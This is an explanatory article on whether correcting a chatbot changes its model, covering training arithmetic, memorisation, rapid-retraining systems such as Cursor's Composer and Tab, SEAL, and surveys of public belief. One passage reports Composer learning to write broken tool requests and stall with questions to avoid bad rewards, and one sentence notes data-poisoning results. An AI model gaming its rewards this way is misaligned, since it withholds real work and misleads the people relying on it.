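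Here σ is the same function that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability, and the number β affects how far the model moves from the frozen copy. At the start *P* equals *P*₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*. The bracket becomes 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and with β set to 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

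The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of these two answers. Training could reduce it by teaching the model about this library or by making the model slightly less likely to say that anything is open every day. With thousands of other pairs in the same training run, the general habit may well be easier to learn than the particular fact.

Some of the data may never affect the weights because the company uses it for testing. OpenAI tells organisations that opt to share their data that it will use the data to identify patterns of use, measure model quality, and inform both evaluation and training. Developers try to keep test questions out of the training data because a model that has seen the answers will get a misleadingly high score. If OpenAI chose the library question as a test item, the user's correction could help it detect a wrong answer from the next model without helping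 to train that model.

A mistake about one library's hours would be very unlikely to show up in the tests before a release, let alone delay it.

OpenAI has told users since at least 2023 that ChatGPT improves by training on their conversations, but it does not disclose what proportion of eligible chats it selects, how much of that material it uses as raw text, or how heavily it weights chats relative to other data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer users a way to find out whether a particular chat contributed to a particular model. A California law on training data took effect in 2026, but King and colleagues expected it to have limited impact because it requires only high-level summaries and is difficult to enforce.

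### The share of one correction

Suppose the library chat gets through all these steps. The question, the wrong answer and the correction total 60 tokens. If the training set contains *N* tokens, the chat makes up 60/*N* of it.

| Kind of training data | Assumed size | Share of one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | 15 trillion tokens | 4 in a trillion |
| A large collection of chats | 10 billion tokens | 6 in a billion |
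| Fine-tuning examples | 100 million tokens | 6 in 10 million |
| Preference pairs | 100,000 pairs | 1 in 100,000 |

In 2024, Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The other sizes are round numbers chosen for illustration. At about three copies of *Moby-Dick* per million tokens, 15 trillion tokens would fill about 45 million copies, and the correction would take up roughly four lines in one of them.

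The chat's share is 2.5 million times larger if the company puts it among the preference pairs than if it puts it in the pre-training text. The company can also train on the same example several times, which multiplies its share.

### Why a tiny share can still matter

A correction's share of the training tokens is not the same as its share of the influence on the model, so these figures suggest, but don't prove, that one correction has practically no effect. Models are trained in batches. If each batch contains 4 million tokens, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.75 million updates. The correction makes up 15 millionths of one batch and is absent from the others.

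Some tokens in that batch have more effect than others. When the model gives the target token a probability *p*, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1. If the model gives "closed" a probability of 0.2, the derivative is −0.8. For a predictable token with a probability of 0.99, it is only −0.01, so the push to raise the score of "closed" is 80 times as strong. Counting tokens therefore understates a correction's effect on the update that includes it, although millions of later updates may weaken or reverse that effect.

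Language models can also memorise rare text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including people's names and phone numbers. Some passages had appeared in only one document each. A single document among millions can therefore leave a trace, contrary to the simple version of the dilution argument.

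But several of those passages occurred many times within their one document. In a test with web addresses from one such document, the largest version of GPT-2 reliably reproduced those that occurred at least 33 times. Some of the same researchers later found that models memorise more as they get larger and as passages are repeated more often. Today's chatbots are far larger than GPT-2, so they may need fewer repetitions, but removing duplicates from the training data makes memorisation less likely.

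Anthropic tells users that its models "do not store text like a database". This fairly describes how weights work, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. Anthropic also says it trains Claude not to repeat personal data that happened to be in the training text, a precaution that would make little sense if models could never reproduce such data.

Data poisoning experiments have likewise found that a small, roughly fixed number of documents can produce a particular behaviour in models of very different sizes.

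So a single correction could affect a later model, by making it slightly more likely to produce that exact sentence in a similar conversation. But the user wants the model to answer questions about the library correctly however people phrase them, and that takes more than memorising a sentence.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorize a text without being able to answer questions about the facts in it. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about some of those people. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce the text but almost always failed to answer questions about the people left out of the fine-tuning. When the training data stated the same facts in several wordings, the models could usually answer. The experiment used artificial data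 and small models, but a single correction also states a fact in only one wording, as the biographies did when the models failed.

For real facts, the number of documents makes a large difference. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many pre-training documents were relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. A model with 176 billion weights correctly answered about a quarter of the questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than half of those that had around 10,000. Models do learn some rare facts, then, but even these questions had about ten relevant documents, and the user has supplied only one.

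### Whether the next version gets the library right

Other training text may also contradict the user's correction. The model presumably said that the library opened on Sundays because of something in its training data. Perhaps most libraries in that data did, or perhaps an old leaflet and four local directories gave Sunday hours for this one. In the second case, if the developer uses the same web pages to train the next version, the training data will contain five statements that the library is open on Sundays and at most one chat in which someone disagrees. That chat also includes the chatbot's original wrong answer, so even it only partly supports the correction.

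The next version could still answer correctly without the correction, for example if the library updated its website before the developer collected new training data. The user could then easily conclude that the correction had worked.

The belief that corrections reach the next version is most plausible when many people make the same correction. Suppose a popular program renames a command and 50,000 users tell the chatbot about it. At 60 tokens each, their corrections come to 3 million tokens, or 3 in 10,000 of a 10-billion-token collection of chats. Their varied wording should help the model answer questions about the new command, and an analyst looking for common complaints would probably notice them. The next version might then give the new command partly because of these users, but it would almost certainly have done so without any one of them. Corrections are less likely to have this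 effect for a small library, which is unlikely ever to attract 50,000 of them.

Even a formal request for a correction doesn't guarantee a change in the model's weights. People who find false information about themselves in ChatGPT's answers can ask OpenAI to correct or remove it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* says the company considers such requests based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Google accepts similar requests under European privacy law. Both procedures cover personal data, so neither would help someone correct a library's opening hours.

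## Systems whose weights do change as people use them

Some AI products retrain their models on users' behaviour within hours, and in some experiments a model's weights change while it works on a single task. But the fastest of these products learn from many users' pooled reactions, and methods that write a particular text into the weights were still mostly experimental in October 2026.

### BlenderBot 3: months

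Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) described it in the subtitle of *BlenderBot 3* as an agent that "continually learns". They explained in a footnote that training would take place "in successive large batches" and that the model would not change during use.

BlenderBot users could press thumbs-down and choose a reason, such as "Nonsensical / Incorrect". The chatbot then gave a templated apology and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The answer became data for possible later research, but someone who answered that the library was closed on Sundays could easily have thought that the chatbot had learned this.

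Meta did train a later version, BlenderBot 3x, on users' conversations and feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers used about 227,000 conversations from August to November 2022. Paid reviewers judged 94.4% of the new version's responses to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original. The researchers used the thumbs ratings and the reasons chosen from the menu, but not the written comments, so a user's explanation of what was wrong had no effect on this version.

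Written comments can be useful for training. Shuster and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment with paid participants, a smaller model's share of good responses rose from 33.2% to 37.0% after training on comments, and to 40.3% after training on better answers that people had written.

Developers can't assume that users' complaints are right. When paid reviewers checked 1,515 BlenderBot answers that users had marked as nonsensical, they judged 53% of them to be good. The reviewers may have missed some factual errors that the users had noticed, but around 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. In a separate test in which half the users were trolls, ordinary training gave an error rate of 31%. Filtering out suspicious users and messages reduced it to 12%, though such a filter could also discard a true correction because of other things the same person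 had written.

### Shorter cycles: weeks, or whenever a business chooses

In March 2026 Elon Musk asked users of xAI's chatbot Grok 4.20 for feedback and promised weekly upgrades, according to *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post by the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR. This is weak evidence that Grok learned from its users, because an upgrade doesn't have to change the weights and a company can read feedback without training on it.

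Some business software makes more direct use of corrections. In January 2026, Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns records of a specialised model's use into training data. If an employee edits a reply the model drafted for a customer, the edit becomes a preference signal. If the library used such a model for enquiries, a librarian who changed "open every day" to "closed on Sundays" would supply both the rejected answer and the better one. That correction might make up a noticeable share of a small training set.

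The new weights would apply only to that business's model, not to a chatbot that everyone uses. Datawizz also says that "continuous" is a configurable setting and that updates must pass tests before release. Its press release includes no measured results, so it shows that companies sell this kind of learning but not how well it works.

### Cursor: hours

The clearest examples of rapid retraining come from Cursor, a program for writing software with AI. Its Composer model writes and edits code on request, and its Tab model suggests the next change while a programmer is typing.

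*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor releases an improved version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for serious faults, and releases it if it passes. The weights stay fixed between releases.

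Cursor reports the following results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

The effects on users' reactions are small, and Cursor's account gives neither the number of users nor the margin of error. The second measure suggests that a written complaint can count, at least as a sign that something went wrong, but that is different from training the model to believe what the complaint says.

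One person's complaint would also be a tiny part of the data. If a cycle used 2 billion tokens, a 60-token exchange would make up 3 of every 100 million tokens. Jackson and colleagues say that the training signal is noisy and that they need large batches to make progress.

Pooled behaviour can also teach the model something users don't want. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer wrote a broken request to use a tool, such as a command that reads a file. Composer learned to write broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a bad reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards to correct both problems.

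Tab has a shorter cycle. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that releasing new weights and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. The training signal is whether programmers accept its suggestions by pressing the Tab key.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

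0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25% and showing nothing when it is lower. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance, −0.15. The real formula also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor has to release new weights quickly because this training method needs users' reactions to the model it is currently training. Once an update changes the weights, the reactions already collected are to an earlier model's suggestions.

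The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model had made 1,000 suggestions and programmers had accepted 300, the new one would have made 790 and they would have accepted about 303. Accepted suggestions would hardly have changed in number, but rejected ones would have fallen from 700 to about 487. On these figures, much of the improvement came from learning when not to make a suggestion.

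Suppose a programmer is building the library's website. Tab suggests "Sunday: 10:00–16:00", but the programmer ignores it and types "Sunday: closed". In the simplified scheme, Cursor records a reward of −0.25 for the suggestion. The reward doesn't contain the word "closed". Training might make Tab less likely to suggest Sunday hours in similar code, or less likely to suggest anything there. Other programmers would get the new weights too.

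Such a signal can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which a coding plug-in reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The plug-in could therefore report a good suggestion as rejected because the programmer stopped to answer the phone.

Retraining this often isn't standard even among coding tools. GitHub attributes improvements in the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions partly to better-filtered data and examples generated by larger models, and delivers them in successive releases. Cursor called its own approach unusual in 2025, saying most other providers released named models every few months.

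### SEAL: one passage at a time

Cursor's models learn from reactions, but a user who corrects a chatbot wants it to learn a stated fact. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues built an experimental system, SEAL, to do this (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025). The model writes training material about each new text it receives, and the software then fine-tunes the model on that material.

The main experiment used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and short passages from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions. The model could understand these passages when they were in its input but couldn't reliably answer questions about them from its weights. The test for each passage had three steps.

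1. The model read the passage and wrote a list of statements that followed from it.
2. The software fine-tuned the model on this material with LoRA.
3. The model answered questions about the passage without having it in the input.

Zweiger and colleagues had previously trained the model to write more useful lists, in two rounds of 50 passages each. For each passage, the model wrote five lists, and the software fine-tuned a copy of the model on each list three times. The list that led to the best answers became an example for further training.

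The table gives the share of questions the model then answered correctly. For the last column, the researchers trained it on material covering 200 passages at once.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and a list by the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
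| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL raised the score on single passages by 14.3 percentage points, but training on the passage alone raised it by only 0.8. Training a model on just a user's sentence may therefore achieve very little. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that models learn usable facts better from several wordings than from one.

Much of SEAL's gain may also come from rewording rather than from the special training. When asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, the original model scored 49.4%, higher than SEAL's main result. Adding SEAL's training to that instruction raised the score to 55.6%.

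The researchers then updated one model on a series of passages and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) proposes a gate that tests each change and rejects it or scales it down if it would damage the model's existing knowledge.

Training SEAL also took a lot of computing time. Testing one list took 30 to 45 seconds because the software had to fine-tune and question a whole model. One round of 750 tests took about six hours on two high-end processors. A model can use a passage immediately when it is put in the context window instead.

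This is also hard to apply to chatbots. Zweiger and colleagues had questions with known answers for every passage, so they could measure whether an update had helped. A user who says the library is closed on Sundays doesn't supply such questions. SEAL could learn the statement even if it was false, and everyone using the updated copy would be affected.

### Test-time training: during a single task

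Test-time training temporarily changes a model's weights before it answers a question. The software runs ordinary training steps on examples from the input, the model answers with the modified weights, and the next task starts from the original weights.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL in this setting, using ARC puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. With the examples only in its input, Llama-3.2-1B solved none of the puzzles. With test-time training, in which the model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them, 20% of its attempts succeeded. This rose to 72.5% after SEAL had trained it to make better choices.

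The researchers tested 40 attempts at eight puzzles, which they had selected because a training procedure designed by people could solve them. That procedure scored 100%. Because of this selection, the results are little guide to performance on ARC as a whole. Training for each puzzle took between half a minute and a few minutes, which is a long time to wait for a chatbot's answer.

Other designs build temporary weights into the model. Titans, which Google researchers presented at the end of 2024, includes a memory module whose weights change as the model reads. Surprising text causes larger changes. A module like this could hold the library correction after the original sentence had left the context window. Unless the product saved the changed weights, the next conversation would start without them.

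### General chatbots in late 2026

People at leading companies have predicted that models will soon be able to keep learning after release, which researchers call continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues that models may soon be able to keep learning by updating their weights, though current systems can't.

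As of early October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced a general chatbot whose shared weights change during conversations. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at a machine-learning conference that year, still describes language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts". It proposes testing whether systems can revise outdated beliefs and combine new facts with what they already know, which is a harder test than whether they can repeat a new sentence.

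Coding may have come first because it provides so much feedback. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* suggests that learning in the weights will first become established in valuable, high-volume work where feedback is clear. Tab fits that description well. Feedback is less clear in conversations about library hours, since a user may leave without showing whether the answer was right.

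The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's paper *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. Cursor's Composer also learns from users' reactions, but less immediately, because Cursor collects them for a few hours and tests the new weights before releasing them.

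### Which form of the belief these systems support

| System | When the weights change | Who gets the new weights | What counts | Form of the belief it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3x | After months | Users of the later version | Ratings and chosen reasons | The next version learns, but from many users |
| Datawizz | When the business chooses | Users of that business's model | Edits and outcomes | The next version learns, within one business |
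| Composer | About every five hours | Users of the new version | Pooled reactions | The next version learns, and arrives the same day |
| Tab | About every two hours | Users of the new version | Accepted and rejected suggestions | The model soon learns for everyone, but only from pooled behaviour |
| SEAL | After each passage, in experiments | Anyone using the updated copy | The text itself | The model can learn a stated fact at once |
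| Test-time training | During a task | The user with that task | Examples in the input | None, because the change is temporary |

Cursor provides the best support for the broadest form of the belief, because a programmer's choices in the morning could slightly change what a stranger sees that afternoon. It provides much less support for the personal form, because its updates don't give each programmer a private model. In March 2026 the company was only exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations.

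Even if a general chatbot adopted Cursor's schedule, one user's correction would be unlikely to teach it the library's opening days. The company would record that an answer had disappointed someone and combine that with millions of other reactions. Five hours later, the model might be slightly more cautious about opening hours in general, but it could still say that this library opens on Sundays.

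## How many people hold the belief

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of people whether correcting a chatbot changes the underlying model, so there is no reliable figure for how common the belief is. Interviews show that some people hold it, in more than one form. The large surveys cover related subjects, such as how a chatbot produces an answer or whether companies train on chats, and their results are easy to mistake for a measure of the belief.

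### Why a simple question would not measure it

Suppose a polling company asks ChatGPT users, "Does ChatGPT learn from your chats?", and 65% say yes. Some may be thinking of saved memory, which can carry a correction into their later chats. Others may know that OpenAI can train later models on their conversations. Both groups would be right. The 65% would also include people who think the model itself changes as they correct it, but the answers wouldn't show how many. The table gives two invented populations that would produce the same result.

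| What people who say yes have in mind | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | 30% | 5% |
| Training of later versions | 25% | 10% |
| The model changes during the chat or soon after | 10% | 50% |
| Total who say yes | 65% | 65% |

The mistaken idea is five times as common in population B. A "no" is also ambiguous. Someone may say no because they know the weights stay fixed during use, because they have switched training off, or because they wrongly think ChatGPT forgets everything when a chat ends.

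The right answer also depends on the product and the date. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about running code. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python in 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default, so expecting it to run code could be wrong for one user and right for another. Similarly, a person who expected ChatGPT to remember last week's chat was wrong in 2023 but may well be right today. A programmer would be correct to say that Cursor's Tab model learns from its users within hours, but the same statement about ChatGPT would be false.

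Many people may have no opinion until a researcher asks for one. When an interviewer asked one daily ChatGPT user how the chatbot produces its answers, she called it a black box and added, "I never thought about that before." A questionnaire that offered her only "yes" and "no" would have recorded a belief she didn't have.

### What people say in interviews

The most useful interviews are from 2023, when Zhang, Yao and colleagues talked to 19 people, nearly all of them ChatGPT users, about privacy (*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, 2024). They asked the participants to draw how the system handled what they typed, then sorted the participants' ideas about how the system improves.

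| What happens to a user's input | People | How accurate this is |
|---|---|---|
| It shows whether an answer was good | 8 | Partly right |
| It trains a model that everyone uses | 8 | Partly right, if they meant a later version |
| It trains a model that only this user gets | 2 | Wrong about the model |
| No clear answer | 1 | |

The eight people in the first row thought that the system would gradually produce more answers like the ones users had been happy with. Zhang, Yao and colleagues note that this resembles how OpenAI used people's judgements to train InstructGPT. But some participants wrongly imagined that the system would pick from stored answers, choosing one that had satisfied an earlier user with a similar question. People who thought of their input only as a judgement of an answer also found it hard to see how the input itself could reappear. One didn't understand how the postal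 code in her prompt could appear in a later answer, although models do sometimes memorise text from their training data.

The eight people who expected a shared model to improve were right that companies can train on chats and that a later model may repeat something from them. One carefully described this as a possibility that the system would use his data "as an output for somebody else". Another liked to test ChatGPT with "all kinds of wild things" and wanted a way to keep those chats out of training, because including them "would just make the AI go insane". He may have been joking, but he seems to have thought his own chats could noticeably harm the model.

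Zhang, Yao and colleagues don't report how soon these eight people expected the shared model to change. Anyone who had in mind a training run months later was close to the truth, but anyone who thought a stranger would get a better answer within the hour held the broadest form of the belief. Anywhere from none to all eight could have held that form.

The two people who expected a personal model are easier to classify. One noticed that ChatGPT's answers improved a lot during a single conversation and concluded that the model was adapting to her. The text in the context window is enough to explain the improvement. The other was reluctant to share her account because she thought other people's messages would spoil her model's training. She was mistaken, because ChatGPT did not yet have saved memory. Her caution would make more sense now that people who share an account also share its saved memories.

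Participants with and without a technical background gave similar answers. Of the nine with a technical background, four saw input as a sign of quality and five saw it as training data. The other ten split the same way, except for one who gave no clear answer. However, both people who expected a personal model were in the non-technical group.

These numbers can't reliably be turned into percentages of the public, because the 19 participants were not a random sample of users and the researchers were trying to find the range of people's ideas rather than measure how common each one was. Even in a random sample of 19 users, finding eight with a particular view would be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true share from about 23% to 64%.

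For *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States in early 2024 about wrong answers it had given them. One of them, a chef, held a more extreme view, that all of ChatGPT's information came from its users. If that were true, correcting ChatGPT would be the obvious way to improve it. Several other participants described ChatGPT as a tool that drew on large stores of material from the internet. But the interviews were about false information, not about learning, so some of those participants may have believed that corrections teach the model but had no reason to mention it.

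### Four pictures of memory

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up saved notes and adding them to the input. The participants were between 19 and 27 years old, and most were current or former university students. The researchers found that participants understood the memory in four different ways.

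Some participants thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation. This is the opposite of the belief that corrections teach the model, since it implies that a correction disappears when the user opens a new chat. It is true of the context window and of chatbots without a memory feature, but not of ChatGPT when memory is on.

Other participants thought of memory as further training. One described a system that collected new information and then trained on it along with the original data. Another asked whether memory meant relabelling past chats and putting them into the model. Thinking of memory this way confuses a private note with a change to a model that everyone shares, and it made the second participant worry about where their data might end up.

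A third view, more common among people with some technical experience, was that the software selects and organises information. One participant thought it added the earlier text of a conversation to each new question, which is roughly how a chatbot keeps track of a chat. Another thought it picked out important points and kept them in a separate memory, which is a fair description of saved notes. Each of them described only one of the system's main parts.

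People in every group admitted that they didn't know how memory worked, including one participant who did AI research but had never used the feature.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues don't say how many people held any of these pictures. They quote two people who connected memory with further training, but both said they wondered about it, which is weaker than believing it. One sentence of explanation might change the mind of someone who is only wondering. Young, educated users in China may also differ from other users in ways that an interview study can't reveal.

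### What chat logs can and can't show

Conversation logs avoid one weakness of interviews, because nobody prompts the user to come up with a theory. O'Brien and colleagues searched for mistaken assumptions in WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot had no user accounts, no web access and no memory of earlier sessions, so a user who expected any of these was wrong.

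The researchers began with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. They had language models flag possible examples of eight mistaken assumptions, then at least one researcher read each flagged conversation. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 were left, and 450 of these contained at least one of the assumptions.

| What the user seemed to assume | Conversations |
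|---|---|
| The chatbot can read web pages | 221 |
| It works like a calculator | 85 |
| It can run code | 84 |
| It can produce images, sound or other non-text material | 62 |
| It remembers an earlier session | 8 |
| It can use the user's own computer | 7 |
| Its knowledge is up to date ("continuous training") | 6 |
| It obeys a command to clear the chat | 5 |

The eight conversations about an earlier session come closest to the idea that a chatbot learns for one user. In one, the user had forgotten some instructions and asked the chatbot to repeat what they had told it "earlier". In another, the user said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the chatbot offered to continue, though it had no record of that conversation. But a user can expect a chatbot to remember a session without believing that the model learned from it. These users may have thought that the company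 saved their old chats and showed them to the model, as several companies now do.

O'Brien and colleagues used the label "continuous training" for people who expected the model to know about things that had happened after its training data ended. The label sounds like the belief that a model keeps learning from its users, but none of the six examples has to involve learning from corrections. In a typical example, a user asked the chatbot to rewrite some code for the latest version of a software library. That user might have thought that the chatbot searched the web or that the company updated it every night.

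The researchers had considered the belief at an earlier stage. Their project started with a workshop in Copenhagen in November 2024, where about 45 software researchers discussed how programmers misunderstand AI tools. The resulting list of possible misconceptions had a "continuous training" entry with two parts, one about knowledge without a cut-off date and the other about a tool that "learns from the user's habits and feedback during use". Specialists evidently thought the second part was worth listing, but the final definition keeps only the first, so the study doesn't count how many people hold the belief.

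O'Brien and colleagues warn against reading their counts as rates, so the 8 and 6 examples in 11,429 conversations (0.07% and 0.05%) don't establish that these assumptions are extremely rare. The screening models may have missed examples, and the second model rejected about half of the candidates before any person read them, so the true numbers could be higher. The examples are also uncertain, since a user who asks whether the chatbot remembers their last conversation may only be testing it. WildChat's users were probably more technical than most, because the chatbot was on a website for AI developers.

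Even with perfect screening and a perfect sample, counting corrections in a log would be almost no help in estimating how many people hold the belief. A user who types "The library is closed on Sundays" to get a better answer now writes the same sentence as a user who hopes to teach the model. Most of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed had tried to correct ChatGPT, some by telling it that it was wrong and others by giving it examples or error messages. Four said that its answers improved and five said that they didn't. Everyone who tried had a good reason to, whether or not they expected the model to learn from it.

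### What pollsters have asked

The survey that comes closest to testing how well Americans understand chatbots is an August 2025 poll of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. They weighted the results to represent the country and published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the answers to two questions related to learning.

| Question | Answer | Share |
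|---|---|---|
| What is AI doing when it responds? | Guessing which words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules | 33% |
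| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |

In the first result, 28% chose the right answer, only slightly more than the 25% expected if everyone had chosen at random among the four answers. People clearly weren't choosing at random, because nearly half chose the database, but some of the 28% probably guessed, so that figure can't be taken as the share who understand how a chatbot writes. Regular users did no better than other people, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% the database.

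The 45% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of people who hold the belief. A person can imagine a database that only the company's staff can change, and a person who correctly answered that the chatbot guesses the next word can still believe that each correction adjusts the patterns the model learned. Some people do think of a database that users can add to. One person interviewed by Zhang, Yao and colleagues thought that ChatGPT searched for its answers and that users' conversations would be part of what it searched.

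The question about how AI learned to write has a similar problem. Someone who thinks users teach the model might well have chosen "people typed in answers to millions of questions", because it is the only option that mentions people supplying answers. But someone who had read, correctly, that AI companies pay people to write example answers might have chosen it too. The question is also about how AI learned in the past, not whether it is still learning. Mishra reports no question about learning from users.

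In June 2026, the search engine company DuckDuckGo asked 1,944 American adults about something closer to the "next version" form of the belief. Its *Survey* reports that 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on people's conversations by default.

The other 47% presumably said they knew. They were right, so that figure doesn't measure how many people are mistaken. Some of them may have thought that training happens while they type, and others that it happens months later, but the company doesn't report asking about that. The 53% could also include people with different views: some who thought that companies never train on chats, some who had never considered the matter, and some who were confident that a chatbot learns from them but had never connected this with the word "training".

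DuckDuckGo also has a commercial interest in the result. It uses the survey to recommend Duck.ai, its own chatbot service, which it advertises as private. An organisation with less at stake might have worded the questions differently. The company set quotas for age, gender and region but did not weight the results. Respondents came from an online panel, so the stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points doesn't account for any differences between people who join such panels and people who don't.

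Other surveys measure how many people use chatbots and so could have formed the belief from experience. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, which found that about half used chatbots. About 18% of all adults, or more than a third of chatbot users, were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them. The published results cover awareness, use and confidence, but not beliefs about how chatbots learn.

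Self-reported experience is a poor measure of knowledge. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave Americans a knowledge score and also asked how experienced they were. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that people who claimed more experience, including frequent users and self-described experts, tended to have views on regulation similar to those of people with low scores. The finding concerns opinions rather than chatbots' memory, but it is a good reason not to assume that heavy users know what happens to their corrections.

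The result would also depend on whether a survey asked all adults or only chatbot users. In September 2025, 59% of the adults in Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) said they had asked a chatbot a question in the past month. In the Searchlight and Tavern poll, weeks earlier, about 30% said they used chatbots at least sometimes. The wording and the samples differed, and some people may not count an occasional question as "use". If half of all adults were users and 40% of users held the belief, users who held it would make up 20% of all adults. People who have never tried a chatbot can hold the belief too, so a survey should report results for users and non-users separately.

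### Questions that would measure the belief

A better survey would describe one correction and ask what it changes, for whom and when. Respondents could read this short story:

*Someone asks a chatbot when the town library is open. The chatbot says that it opens every day. The person replies that the library is closed on Sundays, and the chatbot agrees. The person does not press any rating button, and nobody else corrects the chatbot.*

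For each of the first four questions in the table, respondents would say that the correction makes a right answer more likely, that it makes no real difference, or that they don't know. The last column gives the correct answers for personal ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounts in October 2026.

| Situation or question | What it measures | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the same chat, the person asks about borrowing a book on Sunday | Knowledge of what happens within a chat | More likely |
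| An hour later, a stranger asks about the library from another account | The belief that the model learns at once for everyone | No real difference |
| The next day, the same person asks in a new chat, with memory switched on | Knowledge of saved memory | More likely |
| The next day, the same person asks in a new chat, with memory switched off | The belief that the model learns for one person | No real difference |
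| If the person has not opted out, may the company use the chat to train a later version? | Knowledge of training | Yes |
| Is this one correction likely to make the next version give the right hours? | The belief that a correction will be in the next version | No |

An article in The Conversation (2025) supports the answers about the stranger and about memory.

The two questions about training have to stay separate. A person who answers yes to the first and no to the second understands the matter well. Someone who answers yes to both knows about training but expects far too much from one correction. A single question about whether "the next version learns from your chats" would not distinguish between them.

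Each respondent would ideally see only one of the memory questions, chosen at random, because anyone who read both would notice that only memory differed and could guess what the researchers were testing. Suppose 60% of those told that memory was on chose "more likely", compared with 35% of those told it was off. The 35% would be the estimate for the belief in a personal model, and the 25-point gap would be an estimate of how many more people expect the correction to help when memory is on.

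Respondents should first answer an open question, such as "When someone corrects a chatbot, what changes, if anything?", because the later questions mention strangers, memory and new versions, which would give people ideas they didn't already have. It would also be sensible to ask how sure they are, so that a guess doesn't count as much as a conviction.

Survey questions should avoid "learn" and "train" where possible. The people Willison described, who pasted text into chats for weeks, could sincerely have told a pollster that they had trained ChatGPT. Agree-or-disagree statements carry another risk, because some respondents agree with almost anything. *How One Conversation Changed ChatGPT for Everyone* says that every correction becomes "a small update that reshapes the system for others". That sentence would be a good test of the broadest form of the belief if half the respondents saw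 a statement that said the opposite.

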